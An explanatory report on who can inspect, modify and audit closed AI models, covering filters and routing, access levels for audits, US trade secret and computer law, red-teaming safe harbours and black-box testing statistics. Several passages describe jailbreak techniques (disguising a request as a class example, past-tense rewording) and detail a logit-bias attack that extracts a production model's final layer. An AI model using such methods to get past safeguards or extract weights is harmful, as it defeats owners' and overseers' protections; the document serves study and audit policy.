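# Proprietary AI models: who can inspect, modify and audit them

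## The parts of a deployed AI system and who controls each

A proprietary AI model is one that a company, its owner, has trained and keeps as private property. The owner holds the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run, study and alter the model. Most of the strongest language models are closed models, meaning the owner does not publish the weights and everyone else uses the model through the owner's service or a cloud company licensed to host it. Trade secret law, contracts and computer-misuse law protect the owner's control. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, though they may keep the training data and code private.

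People who depend on a closed model often need information about it that they cannot see. A hospital may want to know why a summary of a patient's notes gave the wrong dose. A regulator may want to know whether the company tested for that mistake, and a researcher may want to know whether other hospitals should expect it. The model is only one part of the system, and what each of them can find out depends on which parts they can access.

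### From the weights to the user

The weights are the central part of the system. Training sets them, and they stay fixed until somebody trains the model further. Owners disclose little about how the weights were produced. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on two models that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, lists the parameter count (roughly, the number of weights), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

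System instructions are text that the model receives before the user's words. They can supply facts that the weights lack. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced a passage in which Anthropic tells its model, Claude, about a suspension of access to the company's two newest models. Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Claude's training data end before those events, so the passage is its only source for them. The model's owner writes the instructions for its own chat product, and a business that builds a product on the model writes the instructions for that product.

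Filters check requests to a model, its answers, or both. A developer can use them to turn one set of weights into two products. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, as the same underlying model. Fable 5, the general release, has filters that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Mythos 5 goes to selected organisations with some of those filters lifted. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress, while the company credited Mythos 5 with the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. An outsider who ran those tests only on Fable 5 would have learned how well the filters work but almost nothing about what the weights can do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*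 (2026) describes the same arrangement for the successors, released in November.

Users cannot always tell that a safeguard is at work. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison, Fable 5 launched with a further set of measures aimed at some kinds of AI research. These weakened the answer without notifying the user, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An affected customer could easily have mistaken the deliberate restriction for the model's ordinary limits.

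Routing determines which model answers. When Fable 5's main filters flag a request, the system passes it to a less capable model (at launch, Claude Opus 4.8) and tells the user. According to Anthropic, this happens in under 5% of sessions. The same product name can also refer to different models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document for the company's August update, distinguishes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol by month of release. Paying ChatGPT users got a new version, while Codex, the company's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. Two researchers who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the week of the update may therefore have tested different models.

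Outside software connects to the system through an API, an interface that takes requests and sends back answers. The owner decides what the interface offers. It may return only text, or it may also give the probabilities of the output words or let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). A cloud company can also host the model for the owner. *Data protection*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, explains that for its Bedrock hosting service, AWS copies each model owner's software into accounts that the owner cannot enter. The owner therefore cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers.

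The contract is the outermost part, and its terms can determine whether the system runs at all. Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even through other companies' clouds. Under AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. A customer that has set its account to keep nothing gets an error instead of an answer. Anthropic decides which customers qualify for an exemption, although AWS holds the data.

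### Inspecting, modifying and auditing

Inspecting a system means looking at its parts and at the records of how they were made. Modifying it means changing a part, and auditing it means checking it independently against a stated claim or standard. A party that can do one of these cannot necessarily do the others.

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API changes how it behaves without seeing its weights. The owner's engineers can inspect and modify everything, but their assessment of the model is not an audit because they are not independent. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect and modify its weights, but has no sure way to check the developer's claim that the training data contained no patient records.

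An auditor can check a claim about an AI system's behaviour without inspecting its internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of the evidence that AI audits need, treats the ability to query the system as the minimum. It argues that AI suits such tests well because an auditor can query a hiring model repeatedly to see how it would behave in practice, whereas checking a firm's human recruiters for discrimination is laborious. Given routing and filters, the results hold for real use only if the auditor tested the same version, behind the same filters, that is used to judge people.

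### Four kinds of access

How much an outsider can inspect depends on the access the owner grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the main kinds of access.

Black-box access allows a person only to send inputs and see outputs. It is enough to count, for example, how many of a model's summaries of 500 test records state a dose that the notes contradict. It does not show whether the model or a filter caused an error, because an outsider sees only their combined output.

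Grey-box access adds limited internal signals, such as the probabilities of the words the model might have written. An assessor can use these to see how close the model came to writing a different dose, which a single finished summary does not show.

White-box access is the ability to examine a model's weights and internal activity, and to retrain it. This access can expose failures that queries miss. For example, an assessor can look in the internal activity for signs that a model has worked out a patient's ethnicity from notes that never mention it, even if no summary reveals it. Casper and colleagues make the same point about models that pander to a user's politics. Queries can find cases of this, but finding none is limited evidence that the fault is absent. It is stronger evidence if nothing inside the model separates conservative users from liberal ones.

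Outside-the-box information is records about the model: training data, code, documentation, internal test results and incident logs. An outsider needs these to learn whether the owner's staff saw dosing errors before release.

Casper and colleagues also describe an interface that lets an assessor run any white-box procedure on the owner's servers without being able to copy the weights. They class this as very light grey-box access. But in their comparison of methods, direct possession of the weights adds only the ability to copy them, so both can fairly be counted as white-box access for testing purposes.

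Other papers define these levels of access differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts access to source code and the training procedure as white-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access and querying a version with the filters switched off as black-box access. Readers of a test report that specifies only "black-box access" therefore can't tell whether the filters were on. Charnock and colleagues consider the time given to assessors separately. They note that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of one Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had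 a week or less.

### A hospital that summarises patient notes

A hospital might use a closed model to summarise a patient's notes before an appointment. The hospital's software pulls the notes from the record system, puts the hospital's instructions in front of them and sends everything through a cloud host's API. Filters check the request, routing picks the model version, and the model produces a summary, which appears on the doctor's screen. The hospital controls the steps before the request reaches the API and after the summary comes back, while the model's owner and the cloud host control the steps in between.

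*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford's hospital wrote the instructions for its ChatEHR system and built the software that fetches the records. An earlier chat application there offers staff 18 models, some closed and some open-weight, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Whenever a model changes or its owner retires it, the hospital's team reruns its tests for the automated tasks that use that model.

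The team also measured errors by splitting each summary into single facts and comparing them with the notes. In 719 summaries from autumn 2025, it estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the notes) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the notes) per summary. Half of the summaries had at most one such error. The team did this with black-box access and the hospital's own records. The method checks only what a summary contains, so it does not count omissions, such as a missing allergy, which may matter more than a wrong date.

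The hospital cannot tell from an error rate where the errors come from. The errors Shah and colleagues found during the pilot were mostly muddled sequences of events, confused lab values and other numbers, mistakes about who had done what, and wrong inferences about the plan of care. A hospital can rule out some causes itself by checking whether its software fetched the right notes and by rewording its instructions to the model. If the cause lies in the weights of a closed model, the hospital can do little except report the fault or move to another model. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, now works around this by linking each fact in its AI-generated summaries to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, so a doctor can check the fact without knowing anything about the model.

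A hospital has less control over the owner's filters. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a rewritten filter that cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's own tests, and mentioned lab results and clinical tasks among the uses that would benefit. Until then, a hospital using Fable 5 might have had clinical questions sent to the weaker model, and it could not adjust the filter, only complain or stop using the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that users of one company that routes requests between models wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

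An organization controls more of the system when it runs an open-weight model itself. Griot et al., in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, describe an assistant that runs entirely within a hospital's secure network. They built it on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried it for a month with 28 physicians at a European university hospital. The developer of such a model cannot remotely replace or switch off the hospital's copy. The hospital can read and retrain the weights if it has the staff, but it must also provide the computers and any filters.

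The table below uses the example of a hospital that rents a closed model through a cloud host. The last column shows what changes if the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

| Who | Query the model | Read the weights | Change the weights | Change the instructions | Replace the version | Withdraw the service | Publish findings | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
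| Owner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its own, not the hospital's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keeps the training data; cannot recall downloaded copies |
| Cloud host | Yes | Holds a copy; its contract governs use | Only with the owner's consent | No | Only among versions the owner supplies | Yes, on its own platform | Depends on its contract | Has no part |
| Hospital | Yes | No | Only if the owner offers fine-tuning | Yes, its own | Can choose among versions on offer | Can only stop using it | Yes, unless its contract forbids it | Can read, retrain and freeze the model |
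| Patient | Not through the hospital's system | No | No | No | No | No | Own experience only | No new power; notes can stay inside the hospital |
| Regulator | Yes, as a customer or under a legal power | Only under a legal power or by agreement | No, but may have power to order it | No, but may have power to order it | No, but may have power to order it | Can force it where the law allows | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Can examine its own copy of the weights |
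| Outside researcher | Yes, but not the hospital's system | Only if the owner agrees | Only if the owner offers fine-tuning | Only in own tests | No | No | Yes, within the terms of use | Can study the same weights, but not the hospital's records |

Some of these limits follow from ownership itself, while others come from choices that an owner or a law could change. Outsiders cannot read weights that a company keeps secret unless the company agrees or the law compels it to share them. But an owner can keep its weights secret and still publish the model's instructions, warn customers before replacing a version, tell users whenever a filter has intervened, or let an assessor run white-box tests on its servers. Governments can also limit the owner's control. For nearly three weeks in June 2026, US export controls kept Anthropic from offering its two newest models.

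## How trade secrets, contracts and computer law keep models closed

An owner keeps a model closed mainly by keeping its weights secret. The law matters when somebody steals the weights, trains a copy on the model's answers or tests the model in ways the owner has forbidden. AI companies may be unable to use copyright against copiers, as film studios and software companies do, because it is doubtful that weights can be copyrighted. In the United States they rely instead on trade secret law, their own terms of service, a statute against hacking and, in theory, a statute against breaking digital locks.

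### Copyright in weights and answers

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that US copyright probably protects neither a model's weights nor its answers. Their main reason is that copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but a program sets the values of the billions of weights, starting from random numbers and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions. The US Copyright Office has likened prompting an AI system to giving "instructions to a commissioned artist", and it will not register what the system makes from a prompt alone. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits engineers who set up a training run.

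Copyright also excludes processes, systems and methods of operation, whatever form they take. Weights are numbers a model uses to turn inputs into outputs, so a court might treat them as purely functional even if it found that they had a human author.

An owner could reply by comparing weights to object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates a program. Courts protect object code from literal copying even though people can't read it, and copying a set of weights also means copying the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas weights aren't a translation of any human text. An owner could also argue that its engineers shape a model deliberately, for instance by training it to take a political viewpoint. But the engineers do this by collecting examples and training until the answers shift, which gives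 them no finer control over the numbers than a prompt gives a user over the words of an answer.

An owner could also claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data. US law protects a compilation only if somebody selected or arranged its contents creatively, and gathering whatever a program can collect from the internet hardly qualifies. The claim would also be risky, because telling a court that a model contains its training data would help the writers and newspapers suing AI companies over that data. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the weights, but a competitor can run them with other software.

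No court had settled these questions when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and they present their conclusions as likely rather than certain. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have similar doubts, since their contracts assign to the user all their rights, "if any", in what the model produces.

The loss of copyright would matter most to developers of open-weight models. An open licence permits copying on certain conditions, and without copyright nobody would need that permission. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests. Owners of closed models need copyright less because outsiders have no file to copy.

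### Trade secrets

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. Model weights kept on a secure server fit that definition well. Training methods, data sources and unpublished test results may fit it too.

Trade secret law forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, such as theft or breach of confidence, or using one known to have been acquired that way. It would cover an employee who copied a model's weights on leaving, a rival who bought them knowing this, and an assessor who signed a confidentiality agreement and then published what it protected. Owners also invoke trade secrecy when people suing over harm ask for internal records.

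Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. Federal law expressly excludes it from the "improper means" it forbids, and state law also permits it. Henderson and Lemley explain that this is partly because a state law without this exception could conflict with federal patent and copyright law, which would then override it.

Trade secret law's exception for reverse engineering could matter a great deal for models that anyone can query. Researchers have recovered the exact values of some layers of closed models from the models' answers. Others have trained imitations. In 2023, for example, a Stanford team built a small model called Alpaca from Meta's Llama weights and the answers of an OpenAI model. Henderson and Lemley find it unclear whether training on another model's answers counts as reverse engineering in the traditional sense. If it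 does, an owner who wants to stop it has to rely on contract.

A company suing over a trade secret also has to show who took it and that they knew what they were taking. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued OpenAI after some of its employees moved there. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a federal judge in California dismissed the suit because xAI, after rewriting its complaint, still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from those employees. The judge did not let xAI revise the complaint again.

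### xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

Trade secret law lets owners withhold information about their models, but a legislature can require them to disclose some of it. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024 and in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in California to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers systems released since 2022. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes a court order that lists the twelve topics a summary must address. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

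xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to have the law struck down. A day later it published a short summary of its own, which it described as revealing no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more.

One of xAI's arguments rests on the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the company's knowledge of where to find good data as valuable property. A developer gains an edge from sources its rivals don't use, so publishing those sources would give the rivals "a roadmap". xAI argues that consumers would gain little by comparison, since they care how a model performs and not what went into it.

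The company also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak on a particular subject, which it says triggers the strictest test courts apply to limits on speech. It further argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague because the list of topics is open-ended and the law does not specify how much detail is enough.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI was entitled to sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims.

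The takings claim failed at this stage because it was too general. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI's complaint conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and did not allege that xAI's own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but he required xAI to identify the secret it was claiming. That is awkward for a company arguing that it should not have to reveal the secret, but courts can take such details under seal, so xAI could still supply them.

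xAI came closest on free speech. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they tell people about products they might use, and courts give governments more room to regulate that. The state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He did not believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary, and gave the example of somebody checking whether a model had trained on certain medical data. He left open whether the law demands more than it needs to, and found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. As for vagueness, he remarked that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

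xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of the ruling as "flawed from top to bottom". Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, summarises the later filings. California argued in July that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. When the judges heard the case on 18 November, one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends.

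The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it rules, and developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

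The same appeals court recently blocked only part of another California disclosure law. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Some of AB 2013's twelve topics could likewise survive while others do not.

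The summaries that companies have published so far reveal little. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly broad. If the state accepts that level of detail, the claim that compliance destroys trade secrets looks weak, though it would be much stronger if the state required companies to name their suppliers.

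The same vagueness limits what the public can learn. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so a patient could not use a summary to find out whether her hospital's notes were in the data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, stresses in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that developers need not publish weights or source code. It also argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of models for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done so. That is a good argument for disclosure in general, but a summary could only report that the developer filtered its data, and outsiders would still have to trust that report.

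### Terms of service

Contracts forbid much of what trade secret law permits. Henderson and Lemley compare the terms that AI companies used in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 forbade customers to use answers "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's consumer terms of May 2024 forbade users to develop products that "supplant or compete with our Services", and extended the ban to training any machine-learning model. Google's terms for its Gemini API, from the same month, also forbade attempts to "extract or replicate the underlying models". Companies can drop such rules at will. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred people from using it to improve other language models. For Llama 3.1, Meta lifted the ban and asked instead that models improved this way carry the Llama name.

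Safety testers can easily break these clauses, even though the clauses do not mention safety testing. Training a small model on a large one's answers, to see whether the large model's faults carry over, counts as training a machine-learning model. Recovering part of the weights to show that it can be done counts as trying to extract them.

Terms bind only people who have agreed to them. Most US courts hold that a visitor to a website has agreed if the site gave reasonable notice of its terms. Such notice is not hard to give, but Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a judge refused to apply xAI's clause sending disputes to Texas because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not make the terms conspicuous enough.

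A bigger gap is that the terms don't bind third parties. If a customer posts a model's answers online and another developer trains on them, that developer never agreed to the owner's terms. The owner might sue the customer, but most terms allow people to share answers, and the damage would be hard to quantify.

Even a claim against a customer may fail, because contract claims rest on state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. The website Genius, where music fans transcribe song lyrics, did not own the lyrics, but its terms forbade copying. It sued Google for displaying its transcriptions, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim on this ground. Henderson and Lemley think a suit over training on a model's answers would look almost the same, since the AI company does not own the answers either.

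In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that copyright law blocked claims by X Corp., the owner of the social network X, against Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. He reasoned that X Corp. was using its terms to set up "its own private copyright system" over material that belonged to its users or to nobody. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be especially likely to fail under this reasoning. Courts are also warier of a company that makes access conditional on a promise not to compete than of one that refuses to deal with somebody.

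Other rulings favour the owners. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts have followed it. Alsup also distinguished contracts negotiated between two sophisticated parties. A hospital system that negotiates price, data retention and liability with an AI company is probably such a party, so a court may not release it from a clause it dislikes. Courts are also more likely to enforce restrictions on harmful use than restrictions on competition. A term that forbids customers to impersonate real people, for example, protects privacy and reputation, which copyright does not. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts may well enforce some narrow terms of this kind, although they would prefer legislatures to ban the harmful uses directly.

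By late 2024 no developer was known to have gone to court to enforce its terms of use. One reason may be that AI companies make unsympathetic plaintiffs. They have collected vast amounts of other people's material, sometimes in breach of websites' terms, and defend this in court as fair use. A company that sued a rival for training on its answers would risk having the judge apply the same rule to its own training data.

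However, owners rarely need to go to court. A company that serves a model from its own computers can close an account without first proving a breach. The legal weakness of the terms is therefore most useful to people who already have what they need from the model, such as a developer with a finished dataset of answers. It is much less useful to a customer or researcher who still needs access.

### Laws against unauthorised access

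The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, applies to anyone who enters a computer without permission or "exceeds authorized access". It is a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. Someone who broke into a model owner's servers to copy the weights would clearly violate it.

For years, many courts read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so broadly that a visitor who broke a website's terms had exceeded the permitted access. The Supreme Court ended this in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, which concerned a police officer who had searched a database for a purpose his department forbade. Because he was allowed into the database, the Court held that his misuse of it was not a crime under the Act, which requires a person to enter some part of a system that is closed to them.

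Henderson and Lemley conclude that breaking a model's terms of use is no longer enough for a claim under the Act. They take the same view of jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get a model to write a password-cracking tool by asking for an example to show a cybersecurity class. That user has evaded a restriction but has not stolen a password or entered a closed part of the system. Some other scholars think the Act might apply because refusal training closes off part of the model. This argument seems strained, since the user sends text through the same interface as everyone else, but a careful researcher cannot ignore it until a court rejects it. Someone who returns under another name after the owner has closed their account is probably in a worse position, because they no longer have permission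 to enter the system at all.

Trespass to chattels, an older civil claim, covers interference with another person's property. Website owners once used it against companies that collected their pages automatically. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that the claim requires harm to the computer itself. Ordinary queries to a model do not cause such harm.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

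Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical lock, such as encryption or a password, that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans tools made mainly for that purpose. For locks that prevent copying, it bans the tools but not the act of bypassing.

Researchers worried that a model's refusals might count as a lock, which would make jailbreaking illegal even for safety tests. Henderson and Lemley consider this unlikely. The section protects only copyrighted works, and a model's answers probably are not copyrighted. An owner could argue that the refusals guard copyrighted books the model has memorised, but most AI companies would not want to admit that in court. Refusals are also weak locks, since rewording a request in the past tense has defeated some of them, and customers can remove them by accident when they fine-tune a model with the developer's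 own tools.

The Copyright Office can grant exemptions from section 1201 and reviews them every three years. In the 2024 review, researchers asked for an exemption for work on AI models, and the US Department of Justice wrote in support of exemptions. The Office refused the request. According to Henderson and Lemley, it reasoned that getting past a model's safeguards by prompting or fine-tuning is not circumvention under section 1201, so researchers did not need an exemption.

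The Office largely agreed with the petitioners about the law, even though it denied them an exemption. Its reading makes a lawsuit less likely to succeed, but a court could still disagree, and researchers have no written exemption to show a university's lawyers. An exemption would not have prevented account closures, because owners don't rely on section 1201 to close accounts.

### Independent researchers and the safe harbour proposal

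Anyone who studies a closed model without the owner's agreement needs an account with the owner or a host. Losing the account can end a project halfway, and the threat of losing it may deter people from studying some questions. In September 2024 OpenAI warned users that it might ban them for trying to make a new model reveal its hidden reasoning. In its terms of December 2023, the image-generation company Midjourney told users that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers were then testing whether image models reproduce copyrighted pictures, which is hard to do without producing some. Henderson and Lemley report that Midjourney removed the passage after researchers complained.

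A lawsuit can be a burden even when it fails. X Corp. sued two nonprofits that had collected posts from its network to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one appeal judge questioned the company's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the groups could be liable for publishing true information. The nonprofits look likely to win, but they have had to defend themselves in two courts.

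*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies voluntarily make two commitments. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) The legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and in the public interest. To qualify, testers would have to follow the established practice for security flaws, which usually means telling the company privately and giving it time to fix the flaw before publishing. The technical safe harbour would protect the same people from having their accounts closed.

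Meta and Anthropic already offered good-faith researchers some protection in 2024, but their terms let the companies decide at their "sole discretion" who had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues regard changing this as the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. A researcher most needs protection when their findings embarrass a company, which is also when the company has a motive to find bad faith.

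One objection to companies promising not to close researchers' accounts is that bad actors would use the same protection. A criminal who wants a model's help with malware may send the same requests as a researcher measuring how readily the model gives that help. The criminal could keep trying and claim to be doing research when caught.

The objection is weak when applied to the promise not to sue. Criminals do not usually report the flaws they find, so they would not qualify, and the threat of a contract claim deters few of them anyway. A company's promise also does not bind prosecutors.

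A company has to decide within hours whether to cut off a user who is extracting dangerous material, before it can know whether that person will report what they found. An outside body could vet researchers in advance, and the company could then agree not to suspend their accounts. This would work for a university laboratory with a planned study, but it would be less help to an ordinary user who finds a fault by chance and wants to check it. It would also let the vetting body decide who counts as a researcher.

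## What outsiders can learn by querying a closed model

Someone with an ordinary account has little more than black-box access to a closed model. If a fault is common, a few hundred requests will usually reveal it. Rare faults are harder to rule out, because a test that finds none may have been too small.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction p of all requests. A single request then goes well with probability 1 − p, and n independent requests all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n good answers and no bad ones wants to know how large p could still be. The usual approach is to rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

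(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a tester sends 10,000 queries and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tester can't confirm that from these queries. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 300 million queries with no failures, as many as the service handles in three days.

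The formula holds only for queries like the ones in the test, so a test made of exam questions measures only how the model does on exam questions. To apply the formula to real use, the tester would have to draw queries at random from the requests people actually send, and the owner keeps those logs. Sending 100 questions in 100 slightly different wordings produces 10,000 answers, but they aren't independent, so the true limit is higher than 3 in 10,000. The limit also doesn't account for people who choose their wording to get dangerous answers. Finally, the formula assumes that the tester notices every failure. A tester who catches only half of them must double the limit.

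A good answer also doesn't show how likely a bad one was. If a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100, a tester who asks once will probably see only a refusal. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that a test is too small to show. They estimate the probability of a bad answer to each test query, measure how that probability rises from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%, and extrapolate to even rarer queries.

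The researchers take the probability q that a query gets a bad answer and convert it to a score, −log(−log q), which rises with q. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, so they can use a test of 1,000 queries to estimate the probability of a bad answer to the worst query in 100,000.

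Researchers tested a method for forecasting rare model responses on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of 90,000 queries was to elicit such instructions, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, about a third of such forecasts understated the risk. The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones, and the researchers checked it only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test.

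This method takes much less work for the owner than for an outsider. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and in most of the experiments they read the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model. Someone who receives only text has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the bad answers. When the researchers did this, they needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries.

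### What the API reveals

The owner decides how many requests a tester may send and what information comes with each answer. Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits can keep testers from reaching statistically significant results. Sending 300 million requests at 1,000 a minute would take about seven months.

Besides the text itself, the most useful information is the probability of each token, which is a word or part of a word. Before a language model writes each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. An API can return the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, which reduce the number of times a tester has to repeat a query.

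Owners have a commercial reason to withhold these numbers, which reveal something about the model's weights. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how. In its last step, a model multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. The length of the internal list, called the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's Llama models, for example, had widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Every list of 32,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns in the table.

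If the width were only 2, every list of scores would mix the same two columns, so a third list would normally be a combination of the first two. To count the columns in a real model, an attacker sends random prompts and collects lists of scores until each new list is a combination of earlier ones. The number of lists collected before that point is the width. When the researchers tried this on Pythia 1.4B, an open-weight model, they got the correct width of 2,048. An attacker can also compute the table itself from the same lists, apart from a mathematical transformation that the attacker can't determine.

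No commercial API returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned logprobs for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. The researchers used this setting to push four new tokens at a time into the top five until they had read the scores of the whole vocabulary. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the last layer of two older models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for a few hundred dollars each. OpenAI confirmed that the figures were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

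OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues list defences that include removing logit bias, refusing to combine it with logprobs, and adding noise to the scores. Each of these also makes the API less useful to honest users. In 2023 OpenAI had already stopped returning logprobs for text that the customer supplied. Outside testers could have used that function to measure the probability of a given harmful sentence in one request, much as Jones and colleagues did from inside Anthropic.

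The main APIs differ in how many logprobs they return. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that in March 2025 OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, Google's Vertex AI for five, and Anthropic for none. OpenAI has since moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message from its GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes getting logprobs from those two models only after switching reasoning off. A tester can do the same, but the results then describe a mode that people are unlikely to choose for hard problems.

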